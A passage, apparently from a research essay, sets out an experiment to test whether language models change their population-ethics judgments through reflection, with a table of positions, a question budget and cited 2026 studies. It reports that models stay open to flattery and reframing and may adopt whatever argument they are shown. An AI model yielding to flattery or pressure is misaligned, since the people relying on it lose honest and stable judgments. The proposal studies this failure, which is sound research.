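| Critical level of 35 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed list without Alice | Equal | Equal | Equal | All equal | Improved 1 |
| Harm minimisation | Equal | Equal | 3 | 1 and 3 tie | Improved 1 |
| Gaps | Unranked | Unranked | 3 | 3 beats 2, 1 unranked | Unranked |

The researcher would then show the model its answers, explain any conflict and ask it to think again. The researcher would record which judgment the model gave up and compare its new answers with the table to see which view it had moved towards.

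The earlier experiments suggest that a test should vary the wording, the order of the options and the point of view, and use unfamiliar names and numbers so that the model can't just repeat a published discussion. Adding a world in which Alice has a welfare of 10 would test whether the model changes its choice just because there is a third option, since on harm minimisation that world makes no difference to the choice between Worlds 1 and 2. The model should also have to act on its view, for instance by dividing a computing budget between existing simulated people and new ones.

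The test would not cost much. Presenting the three pairs and the extra comparison in both orders gives eight arrangements, and presenting all three worlds together in every order gives six more. With four wordings and 20 repetitions, these 14 arrangements make 1,120 questions before reflection and another 1,120 after it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and reasoned answers from five frontier models using 3,000 questions, for about $30. Developers have released newer models since all of these experiments, including successors to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the test should use current ones.

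The hardest part would be telling whether a model had changed its view through reflection or compliance. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model by rewarding moral arguments that the model itself judged to be good. It became more decisive, and the order of the options stopped affecting its answers, but it remained vulnerable to flattery and reframing. Models may also yield more easily to some arguments than to others. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals how frontier AI models diverge on ethical dilemmas* describes a benchmark in which prompts that encouraged rule-based thinking made models much more sceptical of arguments from consequences. Prompts that encouraged thinking about consequences had a weaker effect.

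A researcher could give Francis's arguments against neutrality to some copies of a model, give the best case for a fixed list to others, and let the rest reflect without reading either. If the copies adopted whichever view they had read about, the experiment would have measured how easily the model is persuaded. If most copies gave up the same judgment regardless of what they had read, that would be the first real evidence of what such a model concludes on reflection.
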